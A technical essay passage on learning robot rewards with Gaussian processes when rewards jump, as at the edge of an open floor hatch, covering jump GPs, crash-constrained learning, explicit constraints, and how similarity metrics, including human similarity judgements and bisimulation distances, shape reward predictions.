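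Positional noise can't blur a yes-or-no feature such as consent, but uncertainty about consent can. If the robot believes with probability $p$ that it has permission, and acting is worth 1 with permission and −10 without, the expected reward of acting is $p - 10(1-p)$, which is smooth in $p$. A planner that compares this with zero for doing nothing will act whenever $p$ is above 10/11, or about 0.91, so it may act without permission up to one time in eleven. A rule that admits no trade-off is meant to forbid accepting that risk in exchange for reward.

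## Reward models that allow for jumps

The robot's model failed over the hatch because its kernel correlates the rewards of all nearby spots. Statisticians and engineers have proposed several ways to weaken this correlation at a jump. The methods differ in what the designer must know beforehand and in how much data the learner needs from the far side of the jump.

### Stretching the scale around a threshold

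The objectworld test already contained jumps, because its true reward is piecewise constant and changes at fixed distances from the coloured objects. The binary features encoded these thresholds, so the learner only had to select the relevant ones. With continuous features, it had to find the thresholds itself.

Levine and colleagues expected a stationary kernel to struggle with a reward that is flat over wide areas and changes quickly in a few places. In the tests with continuous features, they therefore passed each feature $x_k$ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, before the kernel measured any distances:

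$$w_k(x_k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(x_k - m_k)/b_k\big)}.$$

The centre $m_k$ sets the position of the threshold, and the width $b_k$ sets how sharp it is. The curve stretches distances near the centre and shrinks them to almost nothing far from the centre, where it is flat.

Suppose the designer places a sigmoid with a width of 1 cm at the near edge of the hatch, $x = 0.4$ metres. The spots at 0, 0.35 and 0.45 then have warped values of 0.000, 0.007 and 0.993. With a length-scale of 0.5 on the warped scale, the rewards at 0 and 0.35 have a correlation above 0.999. The rewards at 0.35 and 0.45 have a correlation of only 0.14, although these two spots are much closer together on the floor.

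GPIRL learns the centres and widths along with the rewards and the other kernel parameters. Levine and colleagues stress that this differs from fitting a sigmoid to the reward, because the reward can still vary in other ways near the threshold. They report about the same accuracy as with the ready-made thresholds. They used the warp in every test with continuous features, so the results don't show how much of that accuracy comes from it.

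As $b_k$ shrinks, the gradient with respect to $m_k$ falls to zero, so the search can get stuck with the centre in the wrong place. GPIRL's random restarts reduce this risk. Each feature also has only one sigmoid. This suits objectworld, where each relevant distance has a single threshold, but the hatch has two edges along the same axis. If all the demonstrations lie on one side of an edge, moving the centre further away from them barely changes the fit, so the prior on $m_k$ determines where the model puts the edge.

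### Rougher kernels and local length-scales

Switching to a rougher kernel, the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, still leaves the true reward of −10 at the centre of the hatch practically impossible under the model. With a score of 1 on each side of the hatch, the predicted reward at the centre is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the true reward is 16 standard deviations away instead of 64. The rougher kernel also makes the model less certain between scores across the whole floor. Two scores now have to be 6 cm apart to bring the standard deviation between them down to 0.17, which the squared-exponential kernel reached with scores a metre apart.

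A non-stationary kernel can limit the roughness to one area. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the Gibbs kernel, which gives each point its own length-scale $\ell(x)$. For one feature it is

$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2 + \ell(x')^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right).$$

The designer has to choose a form for $\ell(x)$. In one example, Mohammadi and colleagues used $\ell(x) = c_1x^2 + c_2$ for a function that varied quickly between 0 and 0.3 and slowly from there to 1. Maximum likelihood gave a length-scale that rises from 0.11 at $x = 0$ to 4.2 at 0.3 and 46 at 1. This fit better than a Matérn kernel. But with positive coefficients the formula always gives the shortest length-scale at zero, so it would not help with a hatch in the middle of the floor.

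Mohammadi and colleagues say that the Gibbs kernel can model discontinuous functions if $\ell(x)$ is suitable. Moustapha and Sudret (2022) say in *Learning non-stationary and discontinuous functions using clustering, classification and Gaussian process modelling* that kernels with parameters that vary from place to place can't handle discontinuities. The formula supports Mohammadi and colleagues, but only when $\ell(x)$ is itself discontinuous. If $\ell(x)$ jumps from 1 to 0.1 at an edge, the correlation between points on opposite sides is at most 0.45 however close they are, so the reward can jump there. If $\ell(x)$ is continuous, every function in the kernel's RKHS is continuous. The designer therefore has to build the jump into the length-scale, which requires knowing roughly where it is.

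Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a kernel derived from a neural network with infinitely many hidden units. It captured a step at zero but not one at 0.5, until they added a parameter for the step's location. Maximum likelihood estimation placed the step at 0.457. If the step were the edge of a drop at 0.5 metres and a robot approached from the right, this estimate would label the first 4 cm of the drop as solid floor.

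### Splitting the floor into pieces

Gramacy and Lee's treed GP (2008) divides the space at a value of one feature, divides the resulting pieces again, and fits a separate stationary GP to each final piece. A score of −10 in one piece then has no effect on predictions in the next. Two cuts, at 0.4 and 0.6, would describe the hatch exactly. But all cuts run parallel to an axis, so a diagonal or curved edge becomes a staircase. Park (2021) objects in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* that this produces many small pieces with very little data in each.

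Park's own method, the jump GP, doesn't try to map the whole boundary. For each place where it needs a prediction, it does the following:

1. It takes the data points nearest to that place.
2. It divides them with a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two features.
3. It predicts from the points on the same side as the target, with zero covariance across the line.

The method fits the line jointly with the means and kernel parameters on both sides by maximum likelihood. It also fits an ordinary GP to all the nearby points and keeps whichever model has the higher likelihood, because discarding data where there is no jump would only add uncertainty. A straight line approximates a smooth boundary well locally but not a sharp corner, for which Park suggests a quadratic or higher-order curve.

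The data don't determine exactly where the dividing point is. Suppose the learner has scores of 1 at 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm and a score of −10 at 50 cm. Every dividing point between 30 and 50 cm splits these scores the same way and so has the same likelihood. At 45 cm, the model predicts about 1 if the dividing point is at 46 cm and about −10 if it is at 44 cm.

### Cluster, classify, then regress

Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, reach a similar result with standard software. They first sort the scores into two groups by value, ignoring location. They then train a classifier to estimate the probability $p(x)$ that a location $x$ belongs to one of the groups, and fit a GP with $p(x)$ as an additional feature. Two locations on opposite sides of an edge differ by almost 1 in this feature, so the kernel treats them as far apart. GPIRL's warp has a similar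 effect, but the classifier's edge can have any shape and depend on all the features at once.

Their introductory example is a sine wave shifted up by 10 between $x = 50$ and $x = 70$, with 100 data points. An ordinary GP smoothed over both jumps and treated the wave as noise. The modular version, fitted to a local neighbourhood of each point, recovered the wave and the jumps, and its uncertainty was high only near the jumps. On four larger datasets, it had the lowest error of all the methods compared, including the original jump GP, in 96 of 100, 76 of 100, 27 of 30 and 95 of 100 runs. In the two datasets for which Flowers and colleagues map the errors, the errors were largest along the boundary, where a safety rule depends most on the model.

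The method assumes exactly two levels, and Flowers and colleagues leave noisy scores to future work. Moustapha and Sudret cluster locations and scores jointly and infer the number of clusters from the data instead of fixing it at two. They then train a classifier and fit a GP to each cluster.

One way to combine these GPs is to use only the one for the most likely cluster, and another is to average their predictions, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a spot a 40% chance of being in the hatch. The first rule predicts a reward of 1, which does not reflect the risk of the hatch. The second predicts −3.4, which is not the reward of any spot on the floor. A planner that has to keep out of the hatch needs to use the 40% probability directly.

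### A benchmark with two regimes

Polson and Sokolov compared a stationary GP (Matérn kernel, $\nu = 5/2$) with their neural network, which predicts the whole distribution of the score. Each test function consists of two smooth random surfaces, one averaging 0 and the other 13, each with a standard deviation of 3. The surfaces meet along a flat boundary that runs diagonally through the centre of the space. The scores have noise with a standard deviation of 2. For each number of features, they generated 20 functions, trained on 1,600 scores from each and tested on another 400.

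The test scores appear to contain the same noise, so even a perfect model would have a root-mean-square error of about 2. The last two columns of the table exclude this noise.

| Features | GP | Network | GP, without noise | Network, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.12 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 1.02 |

With four features, the network's remaining error was less than half the GP's. However, the network was somewhat overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained only 84.5% of the test scores. The test also made the jump relatively easy to learn, because the boundary passes through the centre, so about half of the training scores came from each side, and the difference in level was 6.5 times the noise.

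This comparison doesn't include a jump GP, but Polson and Sokolov ran the modular version on two of Flowers and colleagues' datasets, with about 9,000 training points each. The table shows the average score for probabilistic predictions, where lower is better:

| Model | Curved boundary | Star-shaped boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Modular jump GP | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| Network alone | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Network with a boundary classifier | 0.009 | 0.013 |

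Adding the classifier's output to the network's inputs cut its score by about 70% in both cases. This improvement depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. On the curved boundary, replacing a classifier that was right 99.98% of the time with one that was right 82% of the time raised the score from 0.009 to 0.024. Looking for a jump can also make results worse. On simulated data from a chip factory, where the transition was more gradual, the network alone did slightly better than the modular jump GP.

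### When a failure returns no score

These methods need a reward value from beyond the jump, but a robot that falls over halfway through a trial may not return one. Engineers call this problem learning with crash constraints, and often assign a fixed penalty to every crash. Stenger and colleagues warn that a GP needs a smooth transition between successful and crashed trials, and that designing scores to preserve one can take considerable expertise.

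In the hatch example, with a length-scale of one metre and a penalty of −10 at $x = 0.5$, the model predicted a reward of 11.5 on ordinary floor at $x = 1.25$. With a penalty of −1, it would predict 2.9 there, and with −100, about 97. A designer who raises the penalty to make the robot more careful therefore also gives it a stronger false incentive to go to $x = 1.25$.

Stenger and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces the missing score with a pessimistic prediction from the GP. This avoids the overshoot, but if the prediction is set two standard deviations below the mean, the robot would record its fall into the hatch as a reward of 0.75.

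Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, leave crashes out of the reward model altogether. They fit a second GP to a measurable quantity $g$ that explains the crashes, such as motor current. A successful trial returns a value of $g$. A crash reveals only that $g$ was above some threshold $c$, and the model treats all values above $c$ as equally compatible with it. If the second GP has mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the probability that a trial at $x$ succeeds is

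$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right).$$

With a threshold of 112 amperes, a predicted current of 105 and a standard deviation of 5, the probability of success is 0.92. The learner doesn't know the threshold $c$, so it estimates it along with the kernel parameters, requiring it to exceed the highest value from any successful trial. It chooses each new trial by multiplying the expected improvement in reward by the probability of success.

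This applies the smoothness assumption to the current instead of the robot's performance, which is plausible because the current rises gradually even though performance collapses at the limit. The method needs such a quantity, but when the reward drops because consent is missing, no comparable quantity rises gradually beforehand.

Marco and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems in which safe and unsafe blocks alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Each run had 100 trials, and they repeated it 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of safe trials:

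| Method | 2 features | 6 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three penalty rules | 70 | 65 | 53 |
| Marco and colleagues | 79 | 69 | 78 |
| Standard constrained search | 75 | 48 | 93 |
| Local search with a classifier | 96 | 81 | 86 |
| SafeOpt | 100 | not run | not run |

Half of each space is safe, so with ten features the penalties were hardly better than choosing at random. Marco and colleagues' method still crashed in 21 to 31 of every 100 trials. The experimenters gave the standard method the threshold and the value of $g$ even after a crash, while Marco and colleagues' method had neither. The local search crashed less often but missed better regions further away, and SafeOpt never left the safe region where it started.

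They also used the method to teach a four-legged robot to jump, by tuning four controller settings over 50 trials. If the motors drew too much current, they shut down and the robot crashed. It crashed ten times in one corner of the search space alone. Its best jump reached 78 cm, compared with 65 cm after manual tuning, and drew 104 amperes. The learner estimated the current limit at 112 amperes, but this is unverified because nobody knew the true value. The best settings were close to ones that crashed, so a threshold set too low could have ruled them out, while one set too high would have labelled crashes as safe.

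Marco and colleagues propose the method only for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

### How many failures it takes to find an edge

Suppose a learner knows that the floor is safe at $x = 0$, that $x = 1$ metre lies in a hatch, and that there is one edge between them. If it always tests the middle of the remaining gap, it can find the edge to within a centimetre in seven trials, but on average about half of them end in the hatch. If it moves forward a centimetre at a time from the safe side, it may need nearly 100 trials but falls in at most once. No strategy can guarantee finding the edge without a failure, because as long as every trial succeeds, the edge could be anywhere beyond the furthest spot tried. On a real floor the edge is a line, so the learner has to repeat the search along it or assume its shape.

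The methods in this section can't locate an edge without data from its far side, which a learner that must never fail can't collect itself. Without that data, the jump GP has no second group of scores to separate from the first. The modular version would still sort the scores into two groups, so it would mistake ordinary variation on safe floor for an edge. In Marco and colleagues' model, a learner that has never crashed has only a prior for how far the threshold lies above the highest current observed so far.

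Somebody else may be able to supply them. Engineers can crash a simulated robot as often as they like, and an owner can judge spots that the robot has never visited. In the example above, seven answers would locate the edge without a fall. But the learner there already knew that the floor had a hatch somewhere. Without that knowledge, a learner with two good scores and no sign of trouble between them has no reason to ask about the middle of this stretch of floor rather than any other.

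### Stating the boundary in advance

If the owner knows where the hatch is, the robot doesn't have to learn it. The designer can enter "stay out of 0.4 to 0.6" as a separate constraint and use the smooth model only for the rest of the floor. The reward there is 1 everywhere, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is more than large enough, whereas the full floor needed 27.5 or even 1,100. The designer doesn't have to decide whether to deduct 10 points or 10,000 for a fall, and reward elsewhere can't offset a fall in the planner's calculation. The same approach works for consent, which a designer can make a condition for acting.

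The robot still has to estimate its position relative to the boundary. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 5 cm, aiming 5 cm from the edge puts the robot in the hatch 16% of the time. Reducing this to one in 1,000 requires a margin of about 15 cm on each side, which could make a narrow passage unusable.

The owner or designer must also be able to describe the boundary, which is often possible for physical limits. Marco and colleagues mention that an expert could have estimated the current limit in advance by thoroughly analyzing the motors' specifications. Boundaries that depend on preferences are harder to describe. An owner who can put tape around a hatch may still be unable to say how many reminders a day the robot can give before they become nagging.

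A constraint also covers only the hazards that somebody has listed. If the owner forgets to list a second hatch, the robot predicts the hatch's reward from the rewards of the floor around it.

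## When the measure of similarity ignores what people care about

Whether a reward jumps depends on how one measures distance. In metres along the floor, the robot's reward drops by 11 points at the edge of the open hatch over no distance at all. Suppose the designer instead measures the difference in height between the surfaces under the robot, and the bottom of the hatch is 2 metres below the floor. Every spot in the hatch is then 2 metres from every spot on solid floor, so a Lipschitz constant of 5.5 per metre is large enough. One score on the floor and one in the hatch determine the reward everywhere. (Strictly speaking, this is a pseudometric, because different spots on solid floor are at a distance of zero.)

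Every reward function is smooth in some metric. If the distance between two states is $|r(s)-r(s')|$, the Lipschitz condition holds with $L = 1$, but nobody can compute this distance without already knowing the reward. In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) describe two extremes that require no such knowledge. If all distinct states are a distance of 1 apart, every bounded reward function is Lipschitz, but a score gives no information about any other state, as with the 100 tiles. If all states are zero distance apart, a single score determines every reward, but only constant reward functions are Lipschitz. Choosing any metric in between means assuming that certain differences matter, and that assumption can be wrong.

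### Missing, underweighted and irrelevant features

Suppose the hatch has a cover. The robot gets a reward of 1 for driving across when the cover is closed and −10 when it is open. If the robot has no sensor for the cover, no finite $L$ allows this drop in reward, as with the sleeping child in the first section.

More scores only shrink the standard error around a wrong estimate. If the owner scores the spot 100 times, half of them with the cover open, the average is −4.5 with a standard error of 0.55. After 10,000 scores, the standard error is 0.055, and both true rewards are 100 standard errors from the estimate. If the cover happened to be closed every time, the estimate is 1, and there is no sign of a problem in the data.

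Asking a person for help doesn't solve this either if the learner uses the same metric to decide when to ask, as in Plaut and colleagues' method. If a robot can't sense the hatch cover, the open hatch is at distance zero from the closed one its mentor drove across, so the robot doesn't ask.

A sensor helps little if the metric gives it too little weight. Suppose the length-scale for the cover is 10. From a single score of 1 with the cover closed, the learner predicts 0.995 with the cover open, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true reward is 110 standard deviations from that prediction. A valid norm bound exists, but it must be at least 110, compared with about 10 for a length-scale of 0.5. Data can correct this mistake, unlike a missing sensor. If the owner also scores the spot with the cover open, the learner can fit both scores and shorten the length-scale.

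Features that don't affect the reward also make the learner need far more data. Suppose the robot also records ten such features, such as the brightness of the room and the volume of the radio. If two otherwise identical situations differ by one length-scale in each of these, the kernel assigns their rewards a correlation of 0.007, so the learner can infer almost nothing about one from a score in the other. In Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for problems with irreversible mistakes, total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for $n$ features. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes $10^4$ rounds with one relevant feature, and $10^{22}$ rounds if the designer adds nine irrelevant ones.

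Irrelevant features can also lead to confident mistakes, because they affect which scored situation looks most similar. Suppose the owner scores a closed hatch in a bright room 1 and an open hatch in a dark room −10, and the robot then meets an open hatch in a bright room. Open and closed covers differ by one unit, as do bright and dark rooms. With a length-scale of 2 for the cover and 0.5 for the brightness, the predicted reward is 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the designer swaps the two length-scales, the prediction is −8.8 with the same standard deviation.

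### What a wrong similarity does to a prediction

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, work out the size of such errors in a simple case. Suppose a person has scored two actions, $y_0$ and $y_1$. Each action's reward has variance $\sigma^2$ (which here stands for the whole diagonal entry of the covariance table and not just the noise), the two rewards have covariance $c_p$, and a new action has the same covariance $c$ with both of them. The posterior-mean formula gives

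$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} c & c \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sigma^2 & c_p \\ c_p & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} y_0 \\ y_1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{c\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}.$$

The last step works because the matrix multiplies the vector $(1,1)$ by $\sigma^2 + c_p$, so its inverse divides by the same number. If the true covariance is $c_T$ but the learner assumes $c_S$, its prediction differs from that of a learner with the right kernel by

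$$\left|\frac{(c_T - c_S)(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}\right|.$$

Let both scores be 1, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c_p = 0.2$. If the new action has little in common with the scored ones, say $c_T = 0.1$, the right prediction is $0.1 \times 2/1.2 = 0.17$. A learner that assumes $c_S = 0.7$ predicts 1.17, which is higher than either score. It is also more certain, since without noise its standard deviation is 0.43, compared with 0.99 for the right kernel.

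A mistake about how the two scored actions relate to each other distorts the prediction less. If the learner has the right $c$ of 0.1 but assumes $c_p$ is 0.8 instead of 0.2, its prediction falls only from 0.17 to 0.11.

Scoring more actions doesn't necessarily help. With $n$ scored actions of the same kind, all with a score of 1, the error is

$$\frac{n\,|c_T - c_S|}{\sigma^2 + (n-1)\,c_p}.$$

For $c_S = 0.4$, it is 0.5 with two scores and 1.44 with 100. ($c_S = 0.7$ isn't possible with more than two such actions, because the new action's variance would be negative.) Each extra score adds evidence that all these actions are good, and the learner wrongly applies this evidence to the new one. Scores for the new action itself, or for actions that really resemble it, would correct the error.

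### From simulated morals to human ratings

Wynn and colleagues then measured how much this matters to a learner that chooses its own actions. They gave each of 50 imaginary actions a random morality score $m_i$ between −3 and 3. In each round, the learner chose one of ten available actions and received its score plus noise. A run ended when the learner had picked the best available action five times in a row.

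The learner also received a table of similarities, which it used as its kernel. In the accurate table, the similarity of two actions was $6 - |m_i - m_j|$. To corrupt it, the experimenters replaced the scores of some or all of the 50 actions with random ones before computing the similarities. They measured representational alignment, the degree to which a machine's similarity judgements agree with people's, as the rank correlation between the accurate and corrupted similarities.

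Over more than 2,300 runs, learners with better-aligned similarity tables did better. For a GP, alignment had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average reward and −0.70 with the number of immoral actions. Two other kernel methods gave slightly stronger correlations, up to 0.75 and −0.80. Below a certain level of alignment, using the similarity table gave worse results than a standard algorithm that treated the actions as unrelated. Wynn and colleagues show this crossover in a graph but don't give its value.

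The simulation makes the task easier for a well-aligned learner than it would be in practice, because the accurate table contains nearly the whole answer. The differences $|m_i - m_j|$ determine all 50 scores, up to a shared added constant and a reversal of their order. The experimenters built this table from the reward itself, which no designer could do for a reward that is still unknown.

The second experiment avoided this problem by asking people about similarity and about values separately. The 50 actions were now short descriptions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break to stretch while working from home. About 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions on ten values, with 20 people per value. The kernels came from 16 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and from four GPT models that rated the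 similarity of each pair directly. The alignment of these kernels with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree better with people.

Each learner practised on 25 of the actions for up to 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The table shows rank correlations between alignment and average reward. The last column uses only similarities between practised and new actions.

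| Value | Practised actions | New actions | New actions, practised–new similarities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
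| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, the last column has the highest figures, as the two-action formula suggests. In most rows, alignment also matters much more for new actions than for practised ones, which makes sense because a learner with 1,000 rounds and 25 actions can eventually learn about each one by trying it.

These correlations are based on only 20 different kernels, 13 of them from one collection of embedding models, so something else the better-aligned models share could explain part of the effect. But when Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed the human similarity ratings into each embedding model's kernel, performance improved for every model, which is evidence against that explanation.

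The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the better-aligned learners chose bad actions slightly more often during practice, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated just below the cut-off of 50 out of 100, and that the learners took far fewer of the very bad ones. This explanation is reasonable, though they arrived at it after seeing the results.

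Difficulty is the exception among the ten values. Wynn and colleagues say that alignment had no significant effect on new actions here, and suspect that difficulty depends too much on a person's own abilities. But their figures look worse than no effect, with a correlation of −0.24 for overall alignment and −0.48 when only similarities among the practised actions are counted. Another possible reason is that people who compare two actions, such as stealing and resting, think more about right and wrong than about effort, which would make the same metric good for morality and bad for difficulty.

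A control experiment supports this reading. The experimenters replaced the human values with a trivial reward, the number of characters in the description, and built a second kernel from text length alone. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward to learn | Kernel | Practised actions | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human similarity | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Morality | Text length | 44.1 | 51.6 |
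| Text length | Human similarity | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

With the text-length kernel, the learner took an average of 594 immoral actions in up to 1,000 rounds of practice, compared to 38 with the human kernel. Text length is an extreme case of an irrelevant feature dominating the metric. For the length reward, the length kernel did better than the human kernel during practice but slightly worse on new actions, even though its similarities come straight from that reward. Wynn and colleagues report that the length kernel did very badly on a few splits of the actions, so the control is convincing only for practised actions.

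The human kernel also averages the judgments of English-speaking internet users in the United States about one category of actions. A robot that serves a single household needs to know what that household considers similar.

### Is human similarity a metric?

So far, "human similarity" has meant a table of numbers that a learner can use as a kernel. Psychologists disagree about whether people's similarity judgements have this structure.

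The best argument that they do comes from Shepard (1987), *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. He represented stimuli such as colours and shapes as points in a "psychological space" and found that the probability of transferring a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The appropriate distance is the straight-line distance for dimensions that people perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, and the sum of the differences along each dimension for those they perceive separately, such as size and orientation.

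An exponential decay is a valid kernel with either distance. With straight-line distance, it is the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, the jagged one from the first section. At a tenth of a length-scale, this kernel gives a correlation of 0.905, while the squared-exponential kernel gives 0.995. If Shepard's law is a guide to rewards, the squared-exponential kernel, which is the most popular, makes the rewards of close neighbours too strongly correlated. But the law describes how people transfer responses, not how their preferences vary, so this is only a hint. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, a later paper that recasts the law in more general terms, points out that Shepard's version covers only generalization from one known stimulus to one new one, and only stimuli that fit into a continuous space.

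Tversky disputed that last condition in *Features of Similarity* (1977). He thought that distances between points might suit colours and tones, but that faces, countries and personalities are better described by lists of qualitative features. In his model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = w_0 f(A \cap B) - w_1 f(A \setminus B) - w_2 f(B \setminus A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the features of the two items and $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out. The three terms cover the features that the items share, those that only $a$ has, and those that only $b$ has. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ, similarity isn't symmetric. His best-known example is that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A kernel can't represent this, because the covariance between two rewards is the same in both directions. Wynn and colleagues' survey could not have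 detected it, because they assumed symmetry and collected ratings for each pair in one order only.

People's judgements can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct distance. Suppose a robot has to learn which objects it may hand to a child. People might say that a toy knife is very similar to a kitchen knife (0.9), because of its shape, and that a kitchen knife is very similar to a bottle of bleach (0.9), because both are dangerous, but that the toy knife and the bleach are hardly similar (0.1). If these numbers were the covariances of rewards with variance 1, then the toy's reward minus the knife's plus the bleach's would have a variance of

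$$3 - 2(0.9) - 2(0.9) + 2(0.1) = -0.4,$$

which is impossible. To get a valid kernel without changing the two high ratings, the designer would have to raise the similarity of the toy and the bleach to at least 0.62. The learner would then take a good score for the toy as evidence that the bleach is safe to hand over.

A good metric for learning rewards could still exist despite these violations, because the difference $|r(s) - r(s')|$ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality however people rate similarity. The ratings are hard to use because they mix different kinds of similarity. People rated the knives as similar because of their shape, and the knife and the bleach as similar because both are dangerous. A designer who asked only how similarly dangerous two objects are would probably get more consistent answers, but would have to know beforehand that danger matters.

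### Learning the metric from people

A learner can also adjust the metric, as GPIRL does by fitting a relevance weight to each feature. This helps with underweighted and irrelevant features if those features vary enough in the data. If the cover was closed in every demonstration, the data give no information about the relevance weight for the cover, and the sparsity term in GPIRL's prior pushes that weight towards zero.

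Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask people about similarity before they ask about rewards. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. A neural network $\phi$ turns each movement $\xi$ into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two movements is $d(\xi_1,\xi_2) = \|\phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2)\|^2$. If the person picks $P_1$ and $P_2$ and leaves out $N$, training reduces

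$$\max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + m,\, 0\big) + \max\big(d(P_2,P_1) - d(P_2,N) + m,\, 0\big).$$

This loss is zero when $N$ is further from each of the other two than they are from each other by at least the margin $m$. The loss needs only a ranking of distances, so nobody has to rate similarity on a scale. The learner then models each user's reward as a function of $\phi$ and fits that function to ordinary comparisons.

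Similarity questions come first because a preference in one task may not involve everything the person cares about. Someone watching a robot carry an empty mug may not mind if the mug tilts, so comparisons from this task would not teach the robot that tilting matters when the mug is full. Bobu and colleagues argue that similarity questions draw on all the tasks a person has in mind.

They first tested the method with simulated people. In the harder of two environments, a robot arm moved over a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four features mattered: the distances to the table, the laptop and the person, and whether the arm held things upright. With 1,000 similarity questions, the learned representation predicted these features better than any of the alternatives, and the rewards built on it were more accurate. With 100 questions,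 it had no such advantage.

Networks that learned their representation from preferences often did worse than a network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues think these networks picked up features that merely correlated with the training data. This agrees with Wynn and colleagues' finding that a bad enough similarity measure is worse than none.

Bobu and colleagues asked ten people, most with a technical background, 100 similarity questions and then 100 preference questions each about the same robot arm. Only the table and the laptop were relevant features. A representation trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted these two features twice as well as a random one, and the learned rewards were significantly more accurate ($p = 0.02$). The representation worked about as well for people whose similarity answers were left out of the training, so a household might be able to use one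 trained on other people's answers.

The improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. The experimenters also made the task easier than real use by telling participants which two features to consider, and they acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to find. Even so, some participants struggled to decide which movements were most alike when both features changed. People would have the same difficulty comparing the toy knife, the kitchen knife and the bleach.

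Similarity questions can also miss rare hazards. If one movement in 1,000 passes an open hatch and the questions use random movements, only about three in 1,000 questions will include such a movement. The designer could select these movements on purpose, but only for hazards somebody has thought of. Similarity questions can't make up for a missing sensor either. Bobu and colleagues mention that a robot's state may not include whether the mug it holds is the user's favourite. They deal with such cases by learning a new reward for each context, which requires somebody to tell the robot that the context has changed.

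### Distances based on consequences

A different approach calculates similarity from what happens after each action. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, object that this is too strict, because a tiny difference in one probability makes two states count as completely different. They replace it with a distance that changes gradually. In the form that Le Lan and colleagues use, it is the smallest solution of

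$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a\big) \Big).$$

Here $P_s^a$ is the distribution of next states after action $a$ in state $s$, and $W_d$ is the distance between two such distributions. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the states, $W_d$ is the smallest total distance the grains must move between states to turn one pile into the other.

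Suppose the robot is next to the hatch, where it can stay put or drive forward. If the cover is closed, driving forward takes it to solid floor, where it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the cover is open, it falls in and gets −10 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance $d$ between being on the floor and being in the hatch satisfies $d = 11 + 0.9d$, so $d = 110$. The two starting states, with the cover closed and with it open, have the same immediate reward, but driving forward leads to states that are 110 apart. The distance between the starting states is therefore $0.9 \times 110 = 99$, even if their camera images are almost identical.

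The value of each action if the robot behaves optimally afterwards, $Q^*$, is Lipschitz with constant 1 in this metric. In the example, driving forward is worth 10 with the cover closed and −89 with it open, a difference of exactly 99. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a constant of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the optimal value of a state, which is also the constant under the weights that Ferns and colleagues suggest, since those weights multiply all distances by $1-\gamma$.

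Using this method to learn a reward is a problem because its equation already contains the reward. Ferns and colleagues assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. Leaving out the reward term doesn't work, because $d = 0$ for every pair of states then solves the equation. The transition probabilities spread differences in reward from one state to another, but they don't create any. A designer could replace the reward with something the robot can measure, such as whether an object breaks, but would then have to decide which measurements matter to people.

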